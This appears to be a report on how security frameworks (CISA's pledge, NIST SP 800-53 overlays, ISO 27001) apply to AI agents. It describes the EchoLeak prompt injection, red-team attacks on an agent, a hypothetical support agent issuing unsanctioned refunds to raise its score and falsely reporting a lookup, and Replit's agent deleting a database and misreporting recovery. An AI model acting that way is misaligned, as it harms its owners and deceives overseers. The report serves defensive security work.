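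The guidance handles the false report better than the other failure that involved no attacker, because checking agents' reports against system logs would expose the missing lookup. The same check catches both deception and honest error, so the shop does not have to decide whether the agent deceived anyone.

The guidance does not oblige the shop to report any of the three failures. Its advice on incident response covers recovery from "agent compromise", which in security usually means that an attacker has got in. The UK's summary in New Business also calls for plans to cover agents' failures and loss of control. A shop that wrote its plan from the joint guidance alone could have a tested procedure for the leak but not for the $6,000 failure.

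## CISA's Secure by Design pledge applied to an AI agent

CISA's Secure by Design pledge is only for software makers, whereas the joint guidance addresses everyone who builds, sells or runs an agent. CISA launched the pledge in May 2024 with 68 signatories, and the total later passed 250. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, then CISA's director, compares the programme to the 1960s campaign for safer cars, when people stopped blaming drivers for every accident and pushed manufacturers to fit seat belts. None of the pledge's seven goals mentions AI, so a vendor applying the pledge to an agent has to work out what each goal would mean.

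### Terms and signatories

Manufacturers that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to make a good-faith effort towards its seven goals over one year. The pledge covers enterprise software, including cloud services, but not consumer products or physical devices, though their makers may report progress on them too. Each company decides how to meet each goal and may start with only some of its products. A company that makes measurable progress should publish an account of it within the year; otherwise, CISA encourages it to explain what it tried and what got in the way. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA does not enforce it or verify compliance.

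CISA decided not to remove companies from the pledge if they fall behind. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, explained in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that customers should be able to see which companies had kept their promises and which had published nothing. By late 2024, 248 companies had signed and about 15 concrete reports had been published, although most signatories still had months left. Cable wanted an outside civil-society organisation to judge progress so that CISA would not both recruit companies and grade them.

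Several firms that develop or sell AI signed when the pledge launched, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Scale AI, according to CISA's launch announcement. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267 companies, including Salesforce and Palantir. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not on the list. A signatory can still build its agent on a model from one of these four companies, and none of the pledge's seven goals deals with suppliers.

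CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from just ten firms. These include Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which both sell agents, but no title on the page mentions agents. Most of the titles are about login security, and a few are about software updates, audit logs and classes of vulnerability. Other signatories may have published reports elsewhere, but a customer would learn little from this page about how the pledge had changed any firm's AI agent.

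### The seven goals

The shop in the running example sells goods, not software, so suppose it bought its support agent from a vendor that has signed the pledge and runs the agent on its own servers.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, applies to people but not to the agent itself. The vendor could turn it on by default, or keep reminding customers until they turn it on, and then publish the share of users who have it. The second proof would protect the accounts of the shop's managers, who can raise the $200 refund limit or rewrite the agent's instructions. The agent can't confirm a login on a phone, and it uses a stored credential to enter the payment system. The nearest equivalent safeguard is to make that credential expire quickly and work for only a few tasks.

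CISA defines default passwords as passwords that every copy of a product shares when it ships. The goal of reducing them applies directly to the screen where managers configure the agent, and it needs to extend to the agent's own credentials. If the vendor used one key to connect every customer's agent to its tools, anyone who stole it could reach all of them. CISA adds that only the customer should have its credentials after setup. This is hard to apply to a hosted agent because the vendor's servers need some kind of key to the shop's customer database for the agent to look anything up.

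For the third goal, reducing entire classes of vulnerability, the manufacturer picks one or more kinds of flaw and works to make them rarer across its products. CISA's examples are SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people will open) and errors in how programs use memory, all of which have well-known preventive measures. The goal is useful for agents only if the vendor picks a flaw that matters for them. The support agent's vendor could choose SQL injection, use parameterised queries throughout its scaffolding and truthfully report success without doing anything about prompt injection.

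The pledge's goal on security patches applies well to agents, because CISA expects cloud providers to install patches themselves rather than leave this to customers. But an agent's patch may be a new version of the model or a change to its instructions, and either can alter behaviour unrelated to the flaw. A shop that had tested how its agent handles angry customers would want to repeat the test after each such patch. CISA also asks makers to announce in advance when support for a product will end, and this would be just as useful for the model inside an agent.

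The vulnerability disclosure policy is the most precise of the goals. Within a year, the company has to publish a policy that lets the public test its products, promises not to pursue legal action against good-faith testers, gives them a clear channel for reports and allows them to publish what they find. All of this works for an agent, but it is hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Google's bug bounty excludes prompt injection, and a disclosure policy with the same exclusion could leave researchers unsure whether they may test for the most important attack on agents.

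The goal on vulnerability records needs more reinterpretation. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a unique identifier. Each record should also state the type of weakness, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and identify the affected product in a standard format. Signatories promise to issue timely CVEs for, at minimum, serious flaws that customers have to act on or that attackers are already exploiting. That minimum suits software that customers install. A vendor that hosts its agent can fix most flaws without customer action, so it would rarely have to issue a CVE.

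Finally, manufacturers should give customers the evidence they need to detect and understand intrusions. CISA's examples include logs of configuration changes, sign-ins and access to data, available in the basic version of the product and kept for a period such as six months at no extra charge. These examples apply to agents almost unchanged, since an agent's lookups and refunds are forms of data access. CISA's list doesn't include the text that went into and came out of the model. David C suggests that developers may need to log all of it, along with every tool call. Failed calls are especially useful because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

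### EchoLeak, an agent flaw with a CVE

Microsoft has already handled a prompt injection flaw as an ordinary vulnerability. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee disguised instructions. If Copilot read the email while answering a later question, it could pass internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as the first real-world exploit of its kind against a production system, although it was a demonstration by researchers and Microsoft saw no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

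Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711) and Aim Security released its research.

The public record of EchoLeak, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), has the same fields as the record of any other flaw. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both used the same formula and rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft also judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component and do slight damage to integrity. Within three days, CISA added its own assessment. It reported no known exploitation, judged that the attack could be automated and rated the technical impact as total. Existing institutions could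 therefore describe, rank and publish a flaw in an AI assistant without a new process.

Some fields in a CVE record fit AI agents less well, including the one that classifies the weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, preserves an earlier version of the record, which classed the weakness as command injection. The later version uses CWE-74, a broader category for injection in general. Its definition refers to "special elements", such as the punctuation that lets an attacker break out of a database query. The instructions in the EchoLeak email were written as ordinary business prose, and a filter for unusual characters would have let them through. The category is also too broad to be a good measure of progress, because a vendor that counted its CWE-74 flaws each year could not tell whether prompt injection was becoming rarer.

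The record has no version number either, because Microsoft runs the service and customers never choose a version. In November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft fixed the flaw, the record still included an automated forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts make sense for installed software, which some customers never update, but they are mostly a distraction for a hosted service that the vendor has already fixed.

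Microsoft did not need to issue the EchoLeak CVE to keep its pledge, because customers had nothing to do and no attacker was known to have used the flaw. Cable told The Record that Microsoft and some other companies had chosen to go further and file CVEs for all vulnerabilities in their cloud products. Microsoft 365 Copilot received two more in August 2025, with scores of 8.2 (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787*, 2025) and 6.5 (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774*, 2025). If a vendor doing only the minimum had fixed EchoLeak silently, its customers might never have learned that their files had been exposed. In Europe, manufacturers have had legal reporting duties since 11 September 2026 (OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers*, 2026).

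The repair also seems to have left the underlying weakness in place. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip some links and images from outside content and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's contact with the outside world. These changes are worthwhile because they close routes by which data could leave. But they do not enable the model to tell an instruction from the text around it, so researchers can still look for other routes.

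### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Developers have largely eliminated SQL injection where they use parameterised queries. Security researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if firms build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, and doubts that a comparable fix will end it.

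David C instead sees the model as a confused deputy, like the procurement agent in the joint guidance. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A firm should then assume that an attacker might gain direct use of every tool the agent has, and buyers should distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

Research in 2026 has mostly strengthened this position. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a version of the claim for models of the current type, which convert instructions and outside text into the same kind of internal representation and process them together. The proof combines three results:

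- Once both kinds of text share a representation, the model cannot reliably recover where a passage came from.
- Outside text enters the same computation that determines what the model does next.
- Training uses a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express one instruction in endlessly many ways, so training cannot guarantee resistance to all of them.

The proof does not rule out a different architecture that enforces the separation. The paper compares prompt injection with buffer overflows, a type of memory error that programmers spent decades containing with layers of defences before adopting languages that prevent it. If the comparison holds, prompt injection may eventually become avoidable, but not through a patch to today's models.

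More training is not a dependable substitute. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one thousands of times, which would give the model little practice with others.

The most promising newer defences work outside the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), they have to because English has no formal grammar like SQL's that would let a program tell instructions from data. In 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL that moves the separation into ordinary software. The system plans from the trusted user's request alone, before it reads any outside text, so a sentence in an email can't add a step to the plan. It then tracks where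 each piece of outside data goes. The model that reads the email may still misunderstand it or accept a false claim in it, and *SoK* points out that even the strongest of these designs don't prevent these errors.

A support agent is a hard case for such designs because its job is to do things that strangers ask for. A customer who writes "please refund my order and send the receipt to my new address" is giving instructions, and the agent should follow some of them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that text from third parties often contains legitimate instructions, so a defence that blocked them all would stop the agent from doing its job. It suggests judging each flow of information by whether it suits the setting, an idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. Under this test, the agent could send a receipt to the customer it belongs to but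 not to a stranger. This seems closer to how a good clerk thinks, but it again depends on judgement, which is harder for an auditor to test than a fixed rule.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an attacker can supply false data without giving any instructions. For instance, a customer might give somebody else's order number, and the agent would put it into a refund request.

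Containment can still help a great deal. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four defences in the surrounding software cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. That still leaves a substantial risk for a support agent, which anyone can email as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within 17 emails. Developers may be unable to eliminate prompt injection, but they can eliminate some of its consequences. In Nandy's tests, giving each agent only the tools its role required completely eliminated privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains access that the compromised agent should not have.

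A vendor could choose prompt injection for the pledge's third goal in good faith, because the goal is to reduce a class of flaws, not necessarily to eliminate it. Showing measurable progress would be harder. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that studies of these defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so a vendor could pick the test that made its product look best. A customer would probably learn more from a list of the tools the agent cannot use after reading outside text than from a success rate, and an auditor could check the list.

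### The programme since 2025

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led Secure by Design at CISA, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*. CISA's acting director responded that the agency remained committed to the principles while its approaches "evolve". Companies had been urging CISA to scale back the campaign, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025).

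CISA appears to be maintaining the pledge without developing it much. In January 2026 the pledge's page still invited companies to sign and still listed the original seven goals, although Cable had spoken in 2024 of adding requirements in the second year. The launch announcement now carries the heading "Archived Content". The only dates in the titles of progress reports are deadlines in October 2024 and November 2025.

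The agency also has fewer people to develop it. It was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published a new strategic plan in October (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). It has had no permanent director during President Trump's second term. In November Trump nominated a cybersecurity executive from Palantir, one of the pledge's signatories, but Geller (2026, *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA*) writes that the nomination could face steep odds in the Senate.

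Work on some of the pledge's goals has continued. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued guidance on vulnerability disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). In September, CISA set out a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Experts were sceptical, in part because the plan did not address how records identify the affected software (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). The EchoLeak record has a blank version and a changing weakness type, which suggests that CVE records for hosted AI products will need attention too.

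On 9 November 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit called the Software Safety Institute. In their launch post, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they promise to measure the state of software security and to change the incentives that reward speed over safety. They also want software makers to be accountable for the quality of CVE records. An organisation like this could provide the outside scrutiny that Cable wanted, but the post mentions neither the pledge nor agent security. It discusses AI mainly as a way to find old defects in ordinary software.

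### The three failures under the seven goals

The injected leak is close to EchoLeak, and several of the goals help with it. A disclosure policy gives a researcher a safe way to report the flaw before a criminal finds it, and the vendor can then repair every customer's agent at once. If a criminal gets there first, the logs help the shop work out whose data leaked. The vendor should also issue a CVE in that case if the flaw is serious, because the criminal has exploited it. However, least privilege is not among the seven goals, so a vendor could meet all of them and still sell an agent that can open every customer's account while it reads a stranger's email.

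The pledge's goals would do almost nothing to prevent the unsanctioned refunds. Nobody broke in, so stronger logins would have made no difference. The agent had permission to make each payment, so the vendor could reasonably deny that there was a vulnerability to patch or record. A complete cure for prompt injection would not have helped either. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about multi-agent systems, where authorisation can fail without any hostile text. Web developers likewise still had to decide who could do what after parameterised queries had dealt with SQL injection. The secure-by-design principle might suggest that the vendor should have warned the shop against scoring the agent on closed tickets, or shipped the agent with a daily cap on refunds, but no goal in the pledge requires either.

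The logs are more useful against the false report. CISA wants manufacturers to include records of data access in the basic product so that customers can trace an intruder. The same records would reveal the missing lookup at no extra cost, but the shop would have to think to check them, since there would be no intrusion to prompt it.

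## NIST's plan to extend its SP 800-53 security controls to agents

CISA's pledge doesn't mention least privilege, but the principle has its own entry in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers threats including hostile attacks, human errors and natural disasters. NIST has been adapting it to AI systems, including agents, since August 2025. NIST had not published the part on agents by early December 2026, but its drafts for other kinds of AI explain the method in enough detail to try it on the support agent.

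### Controls, baselines and overlays

SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC), configuration management (CM), and audit and accountability (AU). Each control has a code, a short statement of what the organisation must do, and a longer discussion explaining it. Many statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often someone reviews the logs. Some controls also have additions, called enhancements, that strengthen them. The family code SI stands for System and Information Integrity and is unrelated to the government's new use of "SI" for AI.

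An organisation needs only some of the controls in the catalogue. It judges how much harm a failure of its system could do, then starts from a ready-made set of controls called a baseline. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The organisation then tailors its baseline by removing controls that do not apply, adding others and setting any values that the controls leave for it to specify.

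An overlay is a ready-made tailoring of the catalogue for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in their blanks. Overlays predate AI agents. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), for example, introduces federal staff to one for industrial equipment.

Overlays appeal to firms with agents because assessors can keep their existing methods. A companion document, SP 800-53A, already provides procedures for checking each control. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) list the reuse of these procedures as an advantage of the project. They also expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software.

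### The overlay project

NIST (2025) released a concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project on 14 August 2025. It proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. The paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI systems as mostly software but with "different security challenges and risks than traditional software". ExecutiveGov reports that the paper's example of an agent was an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. Such a copilot works mainly for employees, whereas the support agent acts on emails from anyone.

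The project has moved slowly. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it instead issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or classifies things, and moved the target for a full draft to between April and June (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish the overlay for agents, which combines both agent use cases, after all the others. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

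On 20 October 2026 the project became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). On 2 December its page still offered the January outline for download and listed no agent overlay. Agents, the systems that can act most freely, will therefore probably get their guidance last. The overlays will be voluntary, although some US states give legal benefits to firms that follow NIST's frameworks.

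The January outline covers two systems, one that predicts machine breakdowns and one that screens job applicants. NIST starts from its taxonomy of attacks on AI and looks for controls that would counter each attack. It then identifies which of these an organisation should already have and tailors the controls to the use case. The outline works through 11 controls as examples, of which five are already in the moderate baseline and six would be additions.

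None of the 11 examples changes what a control requires. NIST adds discussion to all of them and fills in a blank in only one, RA-5, the vulnerability scanning control, where it says organisations should scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals based on risk. For AC-6, the least privilege control, NIST explains that the control applies to AI agents as well as people. This is useful because a firm could no longer argue that its agent was out of scope, but an assessor would still test the agent against a requirement written for ordinary users and programs.

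NIST also assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which contains more than 200 controls and enhancements. The overlay may therefore include an enhancement without the control it strengthens. The assumption is reasonable for a federal agency, but a small online shop has probably never attempted the baseline. If it adopted only the overlay, it could end up with advanced protection for its model but weak passwords on its database. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

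### An illustrative overlay for the support agent

The overlay below is an illustration that NIST has not published or endorsed. It applies eight real SP 800-53 controls to the shop's agent, but the settings are invented.

| Control | Setting for the support agent | What an assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | The agent can open only the account on the current ticket and can refund up to $200 without approval | Access settings, and an attempt to open a different account |
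| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | The agent has its own identity, and its credential expires when the ticket closes | Credential records, and a request made with an expired credential |
| CM-3, Configuration Change Control | A manager approves changes to the model, instructions, tools and ticket score | Approval records, compared with the versions in use |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Software checks order numbers and amounts, and a filter scans emails for hidden instructions | The filter's settings, and its results on test emails |
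| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Software blocks replies that contain another customer's data or go to an address not on the ticket | Records of blocked replies, and a test reply |
| AU-12, Audit Record Generation | The scaffolding records every input, output and tool call | A sample of payments, traced back through the log |
| AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | An employee compares 20 closed tickets a week with the log | Signed reviews, and what the shop did about any problems |
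| SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures | The agent stops issuing refunds once they reach $500 in a day | The cap, and a test that exceeds it |

Five of these controls are in the moderate baseline. IA-9, SI-15 and SI-17 aren't in any of the three security baselines, so the shop would have to choose to add them.

AC-6 limits access to what an assigned task requires. This limit is easy to apply to customer accounts, because each ticket needs only one account. It is harder to apply to refunds, because the agent needs permission to issue them before anyone knows which customers deserve one. An assessor could therefore correctly find that the agent complied with AC-6 on the day it issued all 40 unwanted refunds.

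The IA-9 control requires services to prove their identity before they communicate. It suits agents well, and an assessor can test it without knowing anything about language models. But if a customer's email hijacks an agent, the agent will still present a valid credential to a payment system.

It is hard to decide what counts as a change under CM-3. A new model version clearly does, but the shop may not hear about every adjustment its supplier makes. If the agent has a memory, it may also behave differently after each ticket, and no manager could approve every note it stores. A related control, CM-4, requires the organisation to analyse the effects of a change before making it. NIST warns in the January outline that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. Analysing the ticket score in this way might have prevented the unsanctioned refunds, since a manager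 would have had a reason to ask how the agent might raise it. But most firms would treat such a score as a business target and would not list it as part of a system's configuration.

SI-10 works best on inputs with a known format. Software can reject an order number with too many digits, but it has no similar rule for the text of a customer's email. NIST's guidance on SI-3(8) recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". NIST wrote this for predictive AI, where it may be adequate. If NIST copied it unchanged into the agent overlay, it would encourage readers to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, which David C of the UK's NCSC warns against.

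SI-15 has the software compare outputs with the content the organisation expects. This check could stop the injected leak at the last step, even if the filter on incoming emails had failed. It would do little about the false report, because the shop expects a closed ticket to include a note saying that the agent checked the purchase records.

The two audit controls are the best defence against the false report, because AU-12 produces the log of tool calls and AU-6 requires someone to read it. The value of AU-6 depends on what the reviewer looks for, which the signed review form would not show. Comparing tickets with the refund policy would reveal that the goods were not faulty, but a reviewer searching for intruders would see a legitimate agent making permitted payments.

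Under SI-17, an organisation lists possible failures and what the system should do when each occurs. Engineers usually think of failures as events such as a lost connection, but the shop has to count $500 of refunds in a day as a failure too, even if the payment system handled each refund correctly. With the $500 cap, the agent could issue three $150 refunds a day, so the 40 refunds would take two weeks instead of possibly one afternoon. The weekly review would then have a fair chance of catching them early.

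The injected leak would have to get past several of these controls, but only three settings would apply to the unsanctioned refunds: the ticket score's inclusion in CM-3, the comparison with policy in AU-6 and the cap in SI-17. The shop had to think of all three itself. SP 800-53 allows them, and an assessor could check them once they were in place, but a shop that simply worked through the catalogue might never have thought of them.

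### A filter that works until the attacks change

When an assessor checks SI-10 with test emails, the result depends heavily on who wrote them. NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, demonstrated this in January 2025 with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test that gives an agent simulated tasks, such as handling email, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks against the agent, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

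Only the attacks had changed. An assessor who tested the agent a few weeks earlier could have recorded an attack success rate of 11%, perhaps judged it acceptable and signed the report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so neither figure is a guide to the agents that firms use today. But such a test can still mislead, because a control can be present and work as described, yet fail against an attacker who has studied it.

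NIST distinguishes the strength of a control's mechanisms from the confidence an organisation can have in them. Confidence in a prompt injection filter falls as attackers learn to get around it, so a yearly assessment is probably too infrequent. An assessor could also ask when the shop last changed its test emails and whether the people who wrote them had tried to beat this particular filter.

The closest comparison among more recent results is Nandy's 2026 experiment, in which defences around the model cut the attack success rate to 4.2%. The agents and attacks were different, so the figures do not show whether agents have become safer since 2025. Nandy's rate also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. The fixed limits in AC-6 and SI-17 depend less on the kind of attack, because payment software that enforces a cap applies it however an attacker words an email.

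### Protecting information and users

NIST says the overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users". It applies this aim to all five use cases, including the two for agents. The unsanctioned refunds fall under this aim only if NIST interprets integrity broadly, and NIST has not said whether it will. The aim does not mention money, which the shop loses, or whether an agent does what its owner wanted.

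The drafting method makes the omission more likely. In the January outline, the template for each control includes a field for the relevant attack in NIST's taxonomy. Someone proposing a control against prompt injection could fill in that field, but someone proposing a daily cap on refunds might leave it blank because no one attacked the shop.

SP 800-53 itself covers human error and structural failures as well as attacks, and NIST's outline also addresses some accidents. The outline's discussion of CM-4 covers bias, drift (a gradual change in a model's performance) and inaccurate outputs, all of which can arise without an attacker. Its discussion of protection against denial of service, in which a system becomes too overloaded to use, notes that a model's own uncontrolled updates could cause the overload. In both cases NIST still cites an attack from the taxonomy, and it includes the accident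 because a control against an attack also helps with it.

The agent overlay could follow the same pattern. The existing plans rely on the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, but NIST has since drafted a new one that concentrates on agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is meant to inform other standards and future practice guides, so it is a natural starting point for the overlay. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026. It will give NIST a much better list of attacks on agents, but NIST will need another source for what an agent may do wrong by itself.

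NIST could draw on its October guidance with the NSA and CISA, which uses codes from the Cybersecurity Framework for incidents that involve no attacker. In January, NIST also asked reviewers to point out gaps and invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 does not yet contain. A control requiring organisations to compare an agent's actions with the purpose of its task would be a reasonable candidate.

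### Agent identity and the Cyber AI Profile

Other NIST projects may fill some of these gaps sooner. On 17 February 2026, NIST launched a programme to encourage standards for secure, interoperable agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is not a standard, so firms cannot comply with it or be certified against it. At first it mainly gathered opinions, through requests for comment and listening sessions with particular industries.

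The work on identity is more concrete. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing identity standards to agents. These standards help a system identify which agent is making a request, verify that identity and decide what the agent may do. OAuth, for example, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. SPIFFE issues identities to software as it runs. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories from commercial products.

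Several of Booth and colleagues' questions to the public correspond to difficulties in the illustrative overlay. They ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and how to log that intent so that nobody can tamper with it. Conveying and logging intent is especially hard because an agent's explanation may be wrong, as the false report was, even if the log preserves it perfectly.

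The project covers agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control over what they can reach. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and may cover public-facing ones later. The support agent is a borderline case, because the shop runs it but anyone can email it. The project's work on delegation would still help. The agent's credential could link each refund to the manager who authorised the agent to make it, so someone at the shop would be accountable for the total.

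In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that the identity problems of agents are mostly old ones. Employees share passwords with agents, developers give them keys that never expire, and firms grant them more access than they need. The standards to fix much of this already exist. The post warns that, even without an attacker, an agent with broad access might delete an entire dataset while pursuing its goal, and one with narrow permissions might find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. It also warns of the approval fatigue that Microsoft's red team exploited. In October, NIST published the second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

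The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) works at a higher level than the SP 800-53 controls. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI and helps an organisation decide which security outcomes matter most. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues wrote the preliminary draft, which NIST presented for discussion at a workshop in January 2026.

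When Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the project in 2025, they listed "unexpected or inaccurate results" among the challenges of protecting a firm's AI. That is closer to the unsanctioned refunds than anything in the overlays' stated aim. If the final profile made guarding against such results an outcome for agents, the shop would have a reason to look for controls. The profile would not supply them, though, so the shop would still have to wait for the overlay.

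### Public comments

The identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Many of the companies that commented on NIST's agent work sell identity products, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome, but they still disagreed about how far existing methods would suffice.

SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, supports NIST's general approach. It compares prompt injection to attempts to fool face recognition systems, whose engineers expect attacks and use several layers of protection. It also argues for firm limits on what a manipulated agent can do, which supports the use of AC-6.

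Kotz reports that two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, focused on what happens after an agent fails. In their view, organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility, whether the failure came from a stolen identity, a misconfiguration or an agent exceeding its authority. They propose durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. The shop could use such logs to investigate all three of its failures, but only after it had noticed them.

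The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, was more cautious. It said that the identity systems organisations have deployed are still maturing and do not match the detailed controls people expect. For example, a standard may allow a credential that covers one refund on one order, but a shop cannot use it if its payment system accepts only a general key.

Persona (2026), an identity verification company, described the foundations themselves as "designed for a world without agents". An agent can pass every usual login check because a person has legitimately given it the means, and it can then expand what it does without that person's knowledge. Persona proposes tying agents more closely to verified people, which is also what it sells. Its objection has merit regardless, because a login check establishes who is acting only at the moment of login.

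Readers of NIST's August post took the criticism further. One argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another described a case almost identical to the unsanctioned refunds, in which every identity is known and every authorisation is valid, yet the agent has drifted from the purpose it was authorised for.

The controls can still be useful despite these criticisms. The shop could write its refund policy into the payment software, so that a refund requires a return receipt or an employee's confirmation that the goods were faulty. AC-3, the SP 800-53 control on enforcing access rules, could cover this check, and an assessor could test it by requesting a refund with neither. The shop would lose some of the speed that made it want an agent, and honest customers would wait longer for their money.

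## ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 audits, tested on the Replit database deletion

NIST does not certify compliance with SP 800-53, and its overlay for agents may not appear until 2027. A firm whose customers want proof of security now will usually offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, and perhaps a certificate for the newer AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. For each, an outside auditor examines how the organisation manages its risks. A well-known accident in July 2025 is a good test of these audits. An AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then gave false information about recovering it. No attacker was involved, and the agent used its legitimate access.

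### How an organisation earns an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle its security risks. The organisation first chooses a scope, which can be the whole company or only certain departments, sites and systems. The shop in the running example could include its support agent, or it could certify only its warehouse systems and still truthfully advertise that it holds a certificate.

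The organisation then assesses its risks. Staff list the events that could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and name an owner for each risk. The organisation then decides whether to reduce each risk with controls, stop the activity that causes it, share it with someone such as an insurer, or accept it. The standard requires a consistent method but does not set an acceptable level of risk. A manager may knowingly accept a large risk, and an auditor will mainly check that the manager followed the organisation's own rules.

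Annex A of ISO 27001 lists 93 controls for the organisation to compare with those it has chosen. Cloud DevOps Compliance's *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification* lists 37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological controls. The organisation records the comparison in a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control and notes whether it is in place. This statement is usually more useful to a buyer than the certificate, which may be a single page stating the scope.

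The outside audit has two stages. ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained* describes stage 1 as a document review in which auditors judge whether the management system is ready for the fuller assessment. In stage 2, they evaluate whether the system's practices and controls work in operation. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that they assess these against both the standard and the organisation's internal requirements. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, says the usual evidence includes access logs, training records, incident response plans and proof of management reviews. Auditors read only a sample of such records. For example, an auditor might pick 15 of the 300 changes made to a payment system in a year and ask who approved each one.

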